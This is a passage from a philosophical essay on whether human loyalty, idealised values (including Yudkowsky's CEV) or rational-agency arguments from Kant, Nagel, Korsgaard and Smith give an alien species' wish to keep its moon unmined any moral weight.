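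Yudkowsky could also reply that torturing artificial people wouldn't become right just because most humans turned out to favour it. His theory allows him to say this, which is an advantage over the view that right is whatever the majority wants. But we don't know where idealisation would lead even one person. Suppose that arguments Ruth has not yet heard would end her concern for the moon species. On Yudkowsky's theory, she is then wrong to think that the species' wish counts against mining. Critics will want to say that she would lose a concern she ought to keep, but the theory gives them no standard for saying so unless the arguments would change her mind in a way she would reject.

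Moret thinks non-humans would probably do badly. He proposes a *sentientist* CEV, which would count the interests of all sentient beings directly, however little humans cared about them. Moret points out that people tend to care most about those who resemble them, and that they already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for the small pleasure of their taste. If men had treated women that way, we would be even more worried about a machine that consulted only men.

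He most fears suffering on a scale far beyond anything seen on Earth. A civilisation that neglected non-humans might spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations whose minds suffer, or build machines with components that can feel pain. Because these outcomes would be so bad, he thinks even a modest chance of them gives us a very strong reason to prefer his proposal. He calls the reason *pro tanto*, and doesn't claim to know which proposal would be best to attempt, all things considered.

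Factory farming is evidence about people as they are now, and idealisation is supposed to change them. Many people who eat meat know little about farms and prefer not to think about them, so knowing more might change their minds. But it might not, because a preference for creatures like ourselves may survive reflection. It is enough for Moret's argument that nobody can rule this out. His argument about suffering doesn't apply to the moon case, though, because the species never finds out. There he would have to rely on the comparison with the chief executive, which is about who gets left out, not how much anyone suffers.

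Other people would leave non-humans out of a machine's aims for the sake of safety. In a more recent discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a forum post about aligning AI with all sentient beings, one participant saw little point in choosing such a target yet, because someone first has to work out how to align an AI with a single person, and that person's values will then determine the target. Another worry was that a machine might care so much about shrimp that it would want to eliminate humans. A machine that added up every creature's interests might well reach that conclusion if it gave shrimp enough weight, since there are so many of them.

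This is a reason to be careful about what we build, but it doesn't show that the interests of shrimp count for nothing. A mother may refuse to let her son drive her car because he might crash it, and still care a great deal about where he wants to go. A machine that ignores everyone except humans may also be safer for humans, but it is more dangerous for shrimp and for any species whose moon we want to mine.

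### If idealised values don't cohere

So far we have assumed that idealisation has a definite result, but Yudkowsky accepted in the discussion with Ord that it might not. The same person might end up with different values depending on the order in which she heard the arguments. Then there would be no single thing she would want after hearing them all, and her word "right" might refer to several standards or to none. Different people's values might differ even more.

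Yudkowsky suggests considering all the routes a person's thinking could take and looking for what they have in common. "Right" would then be a partly vague word, like "bald". Some men can't definitely be called bald or not bald, but plenty of others are certainly bald. Similarly, poisoning a guest could be definitely wrong even if some other questions had no answer. The Arbital article recommends that designers who find no agreement anywhere suspect their method of idealising before concluding that humans want nothing in common. For example, people who ask for juice all want it free of poison, even if they disagree about the flavour.

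This answer works well for poison, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but it is less reassuring about mining the moon. People who start by thinking about the wishes of the dead might decide that a preference can matter even if its owner never learns what happened, and further argument might never bring them to agree with people who start from the idea that only experiences matter. If so, Yudkowsky's theory implies that there is no fact about whether the species' wish counts against mining. A machine that stayed out of the dispute would leave the decision to the miners, which for the species is no different from siding with them, even if it seems neutral between the people who disagree.

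### Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers would reject Yudkowsky's theory even if everyone's idealised values agreed, because they think it misdescribes what happens when two species argue. Their best-known example is based on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says that water is H<sub>2</sub>O and an inhabitant denies it, they don't really disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

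Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons changed the example to make it about morality. On their Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another, but a different standard governs their use of it. Suppose our use follows whatever has the best consequences, while theirs follows certain duties, regardless of the consequences. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise to spare two strangers an injury, and an inhabitant says it is wrong. This time they do seem to disagree.

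*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* explains that Horgan and Timmons were arguing against causal theories of content, such as the theory that "right" refers to whatever appropriately regulates our use of the word. Yudkowsky's theory appeals to idealised values instead, but it faces much the same difficulty. If a human captain and a Babyeater argue about whether it is right to eat the children, his theory implies that they are talking about different things, like the two people discussing water. Most of us would think that they were contradicting each other. If they are, they must mean the same thing by "right" and disagree about which standard is correct. An alien who rejected the human standard could then be mistaken, and so could we.

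A defender can say that we are noticing a conflict of aims. The captain wants the children to live and the Babyeater wants to eat them, and they can't both succeed. Two countries that claim the same island are in conflict even if they agree about all the facts. Our impression that there is something more than a conflict may come from arguing with other humans, who usually share a question with us. When we feel that our moral arguments ought to persuade someone, Yudkowsky advises us to trust that feeling only if the other person is human.

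The defender can also question the translation. If the human crew translated the Babyeaters' word for "good" literally, as "child-eating", a Babyeater who praised a child-eating parent would be saying something true, and nobody would sense a contradiction. Horgan and Timmons's supporters can reply that this translation leaves out the word's use in choosing, praising and condemning, which is why we would translate it as "good" or "right". So the disagreement is about whether a moral word gets its meaning from the standard behind it or from its role in guiding action.

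G. E. Moore's open question argument is that, whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Yudkowsky answers that this question seems open only because nobody can write out the full human standard. If we could, asking whether the standard was right would be like asking whether A is A. This may explain why the question seems open to us, but not why a visitor from Moral Twin Earth who had the human standard written out in front of her couldn't sensibly ask whether it was right to follow it.

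Yudkowsky's position seems most plausible for very strange minds. A paperclip maximizer's thinking may resemble moral argument so little that it seems natural to say it is asking a different question. The position is harder to accept for creatures like us. If two humans would still disagree about the moon after hearing every argument, his theory implies that they mean different things by "right", even though they sound exactly like people who disagree.

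Even if Yudkowsky is correct about what "right" means, we can't tell whether to leave the moon alone until we find out what idealised humans would think of the species' wish, and whether they would put human wishes first simply for being human.

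## Loyalty to one's own species

Many people would put human wishes first without asking what idealised humans would think. If asked why a sick child should come before a distant alien, they might simply answer that the child is human. Critics call this speciesism. As Jaquet recounts in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), Richard Ryder used the word to draw a parallel with racism, and many critics think that both attitudes are wrong for the same reason.

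Bernard Williams held that every reason depends on the agent's own motivations. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he defends giving human beings special consideration simply because they are human, and he rejects the parallel with racism and sexism.

### More important to us

Williams's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nothing is important or unimportant from the point of view of the universe, because there is no such point of view.
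2. Human beings are important from our own point of view. Since we are human, it isn't surprising that being human matters a great deal in our ethics.
3. People who give humans special weight therefore need not claim that humans are more important absolutely. They may only mean that humans are more important to us.
4. Critics want to replace "she's human" with some other property, such as rationality, self-awareness or the capacity to suffer.
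5. If that property counts because we value it, being human counts too, because we also value that. If it counts because the world is simply better for containing it, the critic is relying on a cosmic point of view, which doesn't exist.
6. The critic's property therefore has no firmer footing than being human.

Williams illustrates how being human works as a reason by imagining that we hear of human beings trapped in a burning building. We would send all the help we could without first asking how intelligent they were. He questions the explanation that humans are special because they have language, literature and technology, asking what those have to do with eating other animals and not humans. He also doubts that anyone who uses insecticide must believe it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects, whose variety he considers as spectacular as anything in evolution.

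Critics can accept that there is no cosmic point of view and still reject this argument. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* include the objection that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. Savulescu likewise says that critics can appeal to properties that human beings value. Grau, who defends Williams, thinks Williams would not really object to someone who valued rationality and sentience but not humanity as such, and would only point out that her values had no firmer foundation than his.

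This is a fair reply, but the critic can use it as well as Williams can. Ruth, the director who wants the moon species to have its way, might give its wishes the same weight as human ones. If that is what she cares about after careful thought, Williams can't say that she has overlooked some fact about the importance of human beings. His argument defends people who favour humans against the charge that they have made a mistake, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason to favour humans herself.

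The claim that all these properties have an equal footing is also open to doubt. *Speciesism & Sentientism* distinguishes favouring one's own species from favouring conscious beings, because some non-humans clearly have interests, but nothing that lacks consciousness clearly does. Someone who ignores a dog's pain because the dog isn't human is ignoring a clear interest, whereas a stone, which feels nothing, may have no interests to ignore.

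Williams has a separate argument against critics who appeal to an impartial observer, an imagined being who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He thinks taking in all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, reply that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau suspects this would be little consolation. He compares the issue to the question in *The Brothers Karamazov* of whether anyone would agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

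Even if Grau is right, it follows only that nobody could bear to feel everyone's suffering, not that a stranger's suffering counts for less. A doctor sorting casualties after a train crash can treat their injuries as equally important without feeling their pain. In any case, the moon species never finds out about the mine, so the mine causes it no suffering for an observer to feel.

### The comparison with racism

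Williams thinks that favouring humans works differently from racism and sexism. He says racists and sexists have seldom treated a person's race or sex as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or moral character of black people or women. People who favour humans usually offer no reason beyond the fact that someone is human. Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental. A racist could cite race alone, while someone who favours humans could offer a bad justification, such as that humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and admitted that favouring humans might still be a prejudice despite the difference.

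But people who favour humans may not be as different from racists as Williams believed. According to Jaquet, when people have to justify treating humans better than animals, they consistently cite a further reason, humans' higher mental abilities. The philosopher Stijn Bruers thinks people care about these abilities and use species only as a quick way to detect them, as an airline may use a pilot's age as a guide to his eyesight. Jaquet thinks people make up the justification afterwards.

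To decide between these explanations, Jaquet imagines glasses through which rational, self-aware beings glow. The glasses are occasionally wrong, but they are a better guide to mental abilities than species is. If Bruers were right, people would buy the glasses and begin to treat humans who didn't glow as badly as they now treat animals. Jaquet doesn't believe they would, and surely most parents would agree, since newborns wouldn't glow. But if Jaquet is right that talk of mental abilities is an excuse, people who favour humans are doing much the same thing that Williams said racists did.

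Williams also relies on the fact that animals can't speak for themselves. He thought this was why the charge of speciesism failed, according to *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a Daily Princetonian column about his lecture on the subject. Women and people of other races have demanded justifications from those who oppressed them, but nobody expects a cow to do so. In *The Human Prejudice* he adds that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thought this was the only question about people of colour would already be prejudiced.

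This difference disappears when the non-humans are intelligent aliens. Williams accepts that they would raise a new sort of question, and says that anyone who thought the only issue was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. The only reason the moon species can't demand an explanation from the miners is that it is far away and will never hear of them. It could understand an explanation and might well reject it. Williams's reply to the charge of speciesism is therefore weaker for aliens than for the animals he mainly had in mind.

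### "Which side are you on?"

Williams ends his essay by imagining that aliens arrive on Earth. He thinks some cases are easy. If the aliens want to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, we defend ourselves. He mentions Robert Nozick's argument that if we may eat animals because they are less clever than we are, aliens who were cleverer than us by the same margin could eat us. Williams isn't sure this works, since a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how much less it understands than the person eating it. But if the aliens did propose to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights.

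Williams then imagines visitors who are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms. They want to live rather closely with us, and perhaps to make the world more disgusting by our standards. Philosophers might point out that the visitors' kindness matters morally and their disgustingness doesn't. Williams leaves open whether that would settle what to do.

In Williams's main case, the alien visitors are fairly good-looking, benevolent and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species, or too much cultural independence, makes a society unstable. They will therefore painlessly rid us of our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as they think necessary. Some humans, whom Williams calls collaborators, want to join the visitors because they think the visitors are right, not just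 because humans can't win. Others resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

Williams thinks the resisters are appealing to an ethical concept, loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. In his view, we already use this concept whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We don't usually spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

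The collaborators appeal to principles that they share with the visitors. Williams says these principles might not settle how two very different species should live together, and that a non-aggression pact might be the best they could manage. But if they do live together, our prejudices may be wrong by those principles, and then the collaborators should agree to lose them. The visitors might also conclude from our history that we are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. Williams doesn't claim that the collaborators would have to accept this, but he says that if they were reluctant, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

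Grau quotes replies by Savulescu and Singer, who answered in 2009, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject our loyalty to the species and accept the verdict.

Savulescu defended resistance in 2010 by appealing to self-interest. Even if morality required people to give up their lives, he argued, they might still have most reason to refuse, as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether someone who believes in universal moral principles could justify resistance by those principles. Self-interest also seems unable to justify some of the most admirable resistance, such as that of a woman with a week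 to live who fights the visitors for the sake of people she has never met.

A simpler justification, missing from both replies, is that the humans don't want to die. Suppose a third species, with no loyalty to humans and nothing to fear from the visitors, hears of the plan to remove humanity. Most of us would still think it had a reason to help, because of what was about to happen to the humans and how much they wanted to live. If that is a reason for the third species, it is also a reason for humans to defend one another, and loyalty can at most make it stronger. The people who want to keep their songs and festivals could similarly appeal to what they want. On this view, Williams's story gives us a reason to take the wishes of a threatened species seriously, whichever species it is.

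Some disagreement remains. If the visitors counted every human wish fairly and still decided that removing us was best, Singer would side with them and Williams wouldn't. Grau doubts that argument will ever fully resolve this, because he thinks the two sides differ in how far they will let a moral theory overrule their ordinary attitudes.

### Who counts as human

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is just a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and neither has any moral importance. He imagines finding out that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't really matter to us. Grau replies that Williams uses "human" in its everyday sense, not a biologist's. The everyday concept is older than any science of species,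 and it would include the silicon half of the population.

Jaquet expects most people to agree with Grau. He discusses two characters invented by the philosopher Travis Timmerman. Anomaly, the child of human parents, has a mutation that makes her a different species genetically, although she looks like any other baby. Irene is a woman with a severe cognitive disability whom a mad scientist has made to look exactly like a dog. Anomaly isn't human if species depends on genes, and Irene isn't if it depends on visible traits. Timmerman thinks that most people who noticed this would stop believing that all humans have a higher moral status than all non-humans. Jaquet thinks they would insist that both characters are obviously human and conclude that the definitions are wrong.

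The everyday concept answers Savulescu's objection, but makes it harder to say whom loyalty to humans leaves out. Shelly Kagan, whose argument Jaquet also discusses, doubts that many people think Superman's agony matters less because he comes from another planet. People may think of Superman as one of us because he grew up among us and shares our way of life, but that would be loyalty to a community rather than a species. He also shares far more of that life than members of an uncontacted tribe do, and Williams certainly didn't mean to leave them out.

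Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) also defends the moral importance of being human. It argues that we have reasons to care about human beings that we don't have to care about other animals, and that humans have rights against us that animals lack. This view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is an advantage over ranking beings by intelligence. If the moon species consisted of brilliant mathematicians, such a ranking would place all of them above some human children. Setiya can deny that a child's claim on us depends on her intelligence, but we can give her full moral standing and still give the mathematicians some.

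Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics such as Singer have misunderstood Williams, and connects his essay with his wider criticism of moral theory. On this reading, we shouldn't expect Williams to provide a test that sorts beings into those that matter and those that don't. Grau cites an older example of Diamond's that helps show why someone might distrust such tests. We don't eat our dead, and since a corpse has no rationality or feelings, valuing those properties doesn't explain our reluctance. Jeff McMahan replies that we can ask whether practices like this count against the theory or the other way round. Williams's essay doesn't give the miners a formula for how much more a human wish should count than an alien one.

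### Whom people would save

Kagan's remark about Superman is partly a prediction about what people believe, and psychologists have tested something close to it. Jaquet reports a study in which Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked participants to imagine the Atlans, an alien species with mental abilities like ours. A human and an Atlan were both about to die, and the participant had time to rescue only one. Over half the participants said they would save the human, and a third said they would toss a coin. When the study replaced the Atlans with a newly discovered species of ape with similar mental abilities, 85% said they would save the human.

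If people cared only about mental abilities, they should have tossed a coin in both versions. The results suggest that many of them also cared about species. But species loyalty can't fully explain the results either, because apes and Atlans are equally non-human and participants favoured the human more strongly over the ape than over the Atlan. They may have carried over their usual attitudes to animals, or perhaps they associated aliens with an advanced civilisation. We can't tell which from the percentages alone.

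Wilks and colleagues found that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do, so people may partly learn the preference as they grow up. Psychologists have also found that people who score higher on speciesism tend to score higher on racism and sexism. This fits the critics' comparison but doesn't prove that the attitudes are equally mistaken, since the same people can hold a justified attitude and an unjustified one.

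These studies describe what people prefer, but don't show that the preference is justified. Even if most people in a town would rescue a neighbour before a stranger, we would still have to ask whether they should. The Atlan study also compares one life with another, so its results may not apply when the human has much less at stake than the Atlan. A participant who would save a drowning human before a drowning Atlan might well refuse to knock down an Atlan's house to give a human a better view.

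### What loyalty permits

If Williams is right that we may favour human beings because they are human, then human wishes may have extra weight, but it doesn't follow that the wishes of other species have none. Williams thinks we have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals, and that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways people treat them. Loyalty to family has similar limits. A mother may carry her own child out of a burning school before anyone else's, but she may not take another child's coat so that hers can have a spare.

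Suppose we count human wishes ten times as heavily as alien ones. The species' wish to keep the moon intact has a strength of 50, and the human wish to mine it for ornaments has a strength of 2. Loyalty raises the human total to 20, which is still less than 50, so it doesn't justify the mine. If a hospital's need for the metal has a strength of 40, its weighted total is 400, and the mine should go ahead. These numbers are invented, and it would be very hard to compare wishes across species in this way. But however large the multiplier is, some human conveniences will be too slight to outweigh a strong enough alien wish.

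The calculation assumes that the species' wish has some weight, and we can't settle whether it does by appealing to loyalty to humans. The sympathy for animals that Williams endorses is largely a response to their suffering, and the moon species won't suffer. The miners need loyalty to justify the mine only if the wish has some weight, and even then loyalty wouldn't excuse them from taking the wish into account.

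The appeal of Williams's alien story is also hard to transfer to the moon case. Williams notices that many people approve of group loyalty in weaker groups, up to a point, and disapprove of it in dominant ones. Humans are the weaker group in his story, where a far more capable species wants to change or remove them, but they hold all the power in the moon case. A reader who sides with the human resisters may be responding to their weaker position as much as to their species, and might side with the moon species if it could resist.

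The teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable. Williams doesn't claim that all of them are, and he acknowledges that lies and violence often accompany them. Family loyalty can draw on years of shared life and care, but almost all members of our species are strangers to us. A defender of species loyalty could say that we share a form of life with them, or that some loyalties don't need any deeper justification. These replies seem more convincing as reasons to help a stranger than as excuses for overriding someone else.

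If the loyalty argument is sound, aliens can use it too. Nozick suggested that members of any species may legitimately favour their own. Williams's claim that humans are more important *to us* likewise supports only an agent-relative reason to favour humans. Each of the five species in Muehlhauser's galaxy could therefore cite loyalty to defend building a machine that served only that species.

We can test how far loyalty should go by reversing the moon case again. Suppose the stronger species wanted our Moon only for ornaments, and explained that its members naturally mattered more to one another than we did. We might accept that they could favour their own kind when lives were at stake, but still think that wanting ornaments did not justify taking the Moon. If we would make that objection, we should be willing to hear it from the species whose moon we want to mine.

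Ruth could vote against the mine and still be as loyal to humanity as any of the other directors. The mine's supporters might call her a collaborator, but the visitors in Williams's story threatened human culture and perhaps human survival, whereas Ruth is only asking people to do without some ornaments.

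## Reasons that hold for every rational agent

Ruth's case for sparing the moon may persuade directors who already care what other beings want, but not Victor, who doesn't care and never would. Several philosophers think he has a reason to take other beings into account anyway. In their view, all rational agents, human or alien, have such reasons simply because they are rational, whatever they want.

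### Kant's law for rational beings

Most of these views descend from Immanuel Kant. In the preface to his *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not just human ones. He thinks a moral law must be absolutely necessary, and that we therefore can't base it on human nature or people's circumstances. If lying were wrong only because of some fact about human psychology, a creature with a different psychology could lie without doing wrong.

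Herrero Olivera (2021) traces Kant's remarks about the inhabitants of other planets through three works, and thinks they offer a perspective on what a human being is. In the English text of the *Groundwork* on SparkNotes, Kant writes that "man and generally any rational being" exists as an end in himself, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. On this view, a human who lied to an intelligent alien would wrong it just as she would wrong a neighbour.

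The miners don't lie to the moon species or use it as a means, and would dig in the same way if it had never existed. But Kant also says that we should make other rational beings' ends our own as far as we can. This duty gives the species' wish some weight, but leaves people much choice about whom to help and how much. Directors who ignored all such wishes would act wrongly, though they might be free to mine this particular moon.

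One of Kant's arguments for helping others starts from a prosperous man who would rather leave everyone to look after themselves. Kant thinks the man can't consistently will that everybody live this way, because one day he may need help himself. This is a good argument against human beings because they are vulnerable, but a being can be rational without being vulnerable. The powerful species that wanted our Moon will never need anyone's help, so it could consistently will universal indifference.

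### One person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel defended what he called pure altruism with an argument that doesn't depend on needing help. In pure altruism, as Adrian Piper's *Nagel's Internalism* explains it, one person's interest directly influences what another does, simply because that interest gives the other a reason. Such a reason is direct in the sense introduced earlier.

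A reason to end one's own pain is agent-relative by Nagel's test, described earlier, and a reason to end anyone's pain is agent-neutral. Nagel first called such reasons "subjective" and "objective"; Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1970 Nagel argued that nobody can coherently accept only agent-relative reasons. His argument, put in the first person, runs roughly as follows.

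1. A stranger is tormenting me. I have a reason to want him to stop, which is that I don't like it.
2. I can also think of the scene impersonally, as one in which somebody torments somebody else, and the victim happens to be me. Seen like this, I am one person among others who are equally real.
3. When I judge that I have a reason, I do more than describe myself. I accept a justification for acting, and accepting it can move me to act.
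4. If I could accept the justification only while thinking "this is happening to *me*", I would lose it as soon as I described the same facts impersonally. Nagel calls this condition practical solipsism, because I would be treating reasons as real only from my own point of view.
5. To avoid it, I have to accept from the impersonal standpoint that there is a reason for the torment to stop. It makes no difference from there which person is me, so this is a reason for anyone.
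6. The same is true of other people's reasons, so their reasons are reasons for me.

Korsgaard (1993) points out in *The Reasons We Can Share* that the basic thought is familiar. People who ask a bully "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" expect him to see that he would resent it as well as dislike it. Resentment involves the thought that his tormentor has a reason to stop.

The argument isn't restricted to humans. If it works, the moon species' reason to want the moon intact is also a reason for every director on the board, including Victor.

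But Victor can answer that everyone has a reason to pursue what they themselves want. He can apply this to himself from outside, saying that Victor has a reason to dig and the aliens have a reason to wish he wouldn't. He still agrees that the aliens are as real as he is. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a related doubt about whether practical solipsism is a real condition or just a way of speaking that people can escape by rewording their principles. Nagel would reply that Victor is only reporting his reason from outside, without accepting it from that standpoint. But if it was only ever a reason for Victor, it isn't clear why he must accept it from outside.

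The appeal to resentment won't persuade the ideally coherent Caligula either. If someone tortured him, he would hate it and fight back, but he needn't think his torturer was ignoring a reason. Resentment seems natural to us because we are already inclined to think our pain ought to matter to other people.

### Headaches and mountains

Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason is matched by a reason for everyone, but in *The Limits of Objectivity* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 1979) he still thinks it holds for pain. He imagines a man in hospital after a fire who understands why his own burns give him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the groans from the next bed could give him any reason to want one for his neighbour. Nagel calls this question crazy because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and this gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

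If your pain gave a reason only to you, you would have to hold the odd belief that you have a reason to take aspirin for your headache although, looked at from outside, there is no reason for you to have any. Nagel also thinks pain is unlike a personal project because people don't decide to want it to stop; they want it to stop because it is already bad. If you have a single dose of painkiller and a stranger's injury hurts much more than yours, he thinks you should give it to the stranger.

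Nagel thinks a person's ambitions give other people less reason to act than his pain does. If Nagel badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as his reason to be rid of a headache, but other people have little reason, if any, to care whether he succeeds. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he makes the same point about a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. Anyone has a reason to want the man's headache to stop, but not to want him to reach the top. Nagel doesn't claim to find every human project intelligible from outside, and says that the wish to run twenty-six miles without stopping belongs to a value system completely alien to him.

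Nagel distinguishes two things we might mean when we say that something is valuable to a person who wants it. We might mean that it is good, from anyone's point of view, for people to get what they want. Or we might mean that wanting it makes it valuable *to them*, which gives nobody else a reason. He thinks the first is roughly true of desires that come over us and the second of desires we adopt, and he concludes that satisfying preferences has no general agent-neutral value. On his view, a climber's success gives others a reason mainly because success is pleasant and failure is painful. He also thinks everyone has some reason to care that others have food, health and the freedom to run their own lives, whatever they do with that freedom.

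T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point in *Preference and urgency* (1975). He imagines a man who would gladly go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the man cares more about the monument, it doesn't follow that his claim to our help in building it is as strong as his claim would be to our help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon concludes that we seem to judge the urgency of people's claims by objective standards, not by how strongly they want things. He admits that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular.

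If these judgements are right, they apply across species. Any human who can help an alien in agony has a reason to do so, because agony is awful whoever feels it. If an alien wants to cover its home planet in blue tiles, we may have no reason to send tiles. Nagel's theory seems to give the miners no direct agent-neutral reason to hold back in the original moon case, where the species never finds out, but it does give them one in the variant where the species finds out and grieves.

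The boundary between the two kinds of desire is less clear for aliens than for humans. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) lists three marks of the desires that Nagel thinks make no claim on others: people choose them, not everyone shares them, and they concern something other than what a person's life is like from the inside. A human climber's desire to climb has all three. But if every member of the moon species were born wanting the moon left alone, as every human is born wanting not to burn, that desire would be neither chosen nor unusual within the species. It would have only the third mark, because it concerns the moon rather than anyone's experience.

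That mark explains many of our judgements. A patient may not want students to practise examinations on her under anaesthetic. Most of us think a student who does so anyway wrongs her, even if she never finds out. Nagel could say that her body is about as close to home as anything can be, whereas the moon isn't. But the example shows that a preference can matter without anyone feeling its frustration. One objection in the MIT handout is that everybody seems to value getting what they want, and nobody exactly chooses to value it. The climber wants the summit, not the feeling of having reached it. Nagel needs a separate argument to show that success itself has no value from outside, and it is doubtful, according to the handout, that he supplies one.

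Both examples are also about helping, whereas the moon species needs only restraint from us. Someone who won't pay for the monument may still think it wrong to knock it down, so the fact that we owe little to other people's expeditions doesn't settle the moon case.

Nagel's later view is compatible with the ideal Caligula, because Nagel no longer says that someone who denies that others' pain matters has contradicted himself. He now says that the denial isn't credible, and that anyone who makes it has the burden of proof. This is a safer claim than the one he made in 1970, but it depends more on the listener knowing what pain is like, as a human who has been burned does. A paperclip maximizer that has never felt anything would have only our word that pain is awful, and a shortage of paperclips might seem as obviously awful to it as pain does to us.

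### Korsgaard on sharing ends

Christine Korsgaard thinks Nagel retreated too far because he misdescribed ambitions. She considers a man who wants a statue of himself to stand on campus after his death. He won't see the campus or enjoy knowing that he got his way, so the example closely resembles the moon case. Nagel's question is why one man's wish should settle what the campus ought to look like. Korsgaard agrees that this wish gives nobody else a reason, and suspects that it doesn't give the man one either, because it is just vanity.

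Most ambitions aren't like this, she argues. She would like to write a book on Kant's ethics good enough that every ethics class has to read it, but she wouldn't want classes to read it if it were bad. She thinks somebody should write such a book, and she wants to be the one who does. Others can agree that the book should be written, even if only her friends care whether she writes it. Similarly, a mountaineer explaining why she climbs will talk about the widening views, the struggle with the weather and the mastery of fear. She doesn't think climbing is worthwhile merely because she wants to do it.

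Korsgaard's view lies between two more familiar ones. One holds that values apply to everyone and would exist even if there were nobody to recognize them, and the other that each value belongs only to the person who holds it. She thinks that values begin as one person's and become shared through the attitude people take to one another. In her view, we should therefore help others with their ends out of respect for *them*, without first deciding that the ends are valuable. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she went further and argued that reasons are public by nature, much as the meanings of words are.

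Korsgaard describes people's projects as expressions of "our common humanity", and says that if we listen to people who can explain their ambitions, we hear "the familiar voice of humanity, not the voice of alien idiosyncrasies". Kantians generally use "humanity" for the capacity to set oneself ends, which the moon species has, so her wording need not exclude actual aliens. Her later book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) argues that the good of non-rational animals matters too, because things can also go well or badly for them.

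On Korsgaard's view, the miners should want to know why the species cares about the moon. If its rulers think the craters resemble their founder's profile, the wish may deserve no more respect than the statue. If the moon preserves the oldest undisturbed surface in that part of the galaxy, humans could see the point and perhaps come to care about it themselves. If the miners can't find out the reason, assuming that there is something to understand seems closer to the spirit of her view. Korsgaard doesn't think anyone must serve everybody's ends, which would be impossible. She says that nearness helps to decide whose ends call for action, and although the species is light years away, the miners are on the moon it cares about.

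This is an attractive account of how to treat others, but Caligula can resist it. He understands his victims when they beg him to stop, and he may agree that they have reasons to beg. A Kantian will say that if he thinks his own ends are worth pursuing because he has set them, he must think the same of theirs. He can answer that he just wants to pursue his ends and has never thought they were *worth* pursuing. If that is coherent, sharing reasons is something that agents like us do, but reason alone doesn't require it.

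### Smith's ideal agents

Michael Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* (2018), starts only from what it takes to be a rational agent. He observes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers only what humans do to one another, and he looks for standards that would apply to every possible agent, including extraterrestrials. All agents form beliefs and act on desires, and they can do both badly. A fish that swims towards food that isn't there fails by its own standards, and so does a person who wants above all to be healthy but eats an unhealthy dish because it smells delicious. She might have stopped herself by imagining her mother's disappointed face, though Smith allows that this method may not work for aliens who never had mothers.

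His argument that reason requires more than this goes in stages.

1. An ideal agent would be as good as possible at two things, finding out what the world is like, whatever it is like, and satisfying its desires, whatever they are.
2. These abilities can conflict. Someone who wants to believe that grass is red can't both satisfy that desire and know the colour of grass.
3. To be reliably good at both, an ideal agent must therefore want, more than it wants most other things, not to interfere with its own ability to learn and to act. It must also want to develop these abilities and keep them.
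4. The agent's later self depends on what its present self does, so these desires must extend to the future.
5. Other agents can also interfere with it or fail to help when it needs them. Its abilities would be most secure if those around it were ideal agents too, who wanted to help it and not to interfere.
6. Every ideal agent therefore wants to help all agents to acquire and keep these abilities, and not to interfere when they use them.

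If Smith is right, Victor has a reason to help others and not interfere with them, because a perfectly rational Victor would want to do so. Smith even thinks that something like liberal morality follows, with education, health care and freedom for everyone. This needn't conflict with Williams's claim that people have only the reasons that sound deliberation could lead them to, because Smith would be saying that sound deliberation leads everyone to the same reasons.

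The move from one's own future to other agents is the weakest part of Smith's argument. My abilities may well be more secure if my neighbours want to help me. That makes helpful neighbours good for me to have, but it doesn't show that I am defective if I don't want to help *them*. Smith relies on the idea that ideal agents must all be alike, so that whatever makes my neighbours ideal must be true of me as well. But Caligula can welcome helpful neighbours because they are convenient for him, without agreeing that helpfulness is part of being rational.

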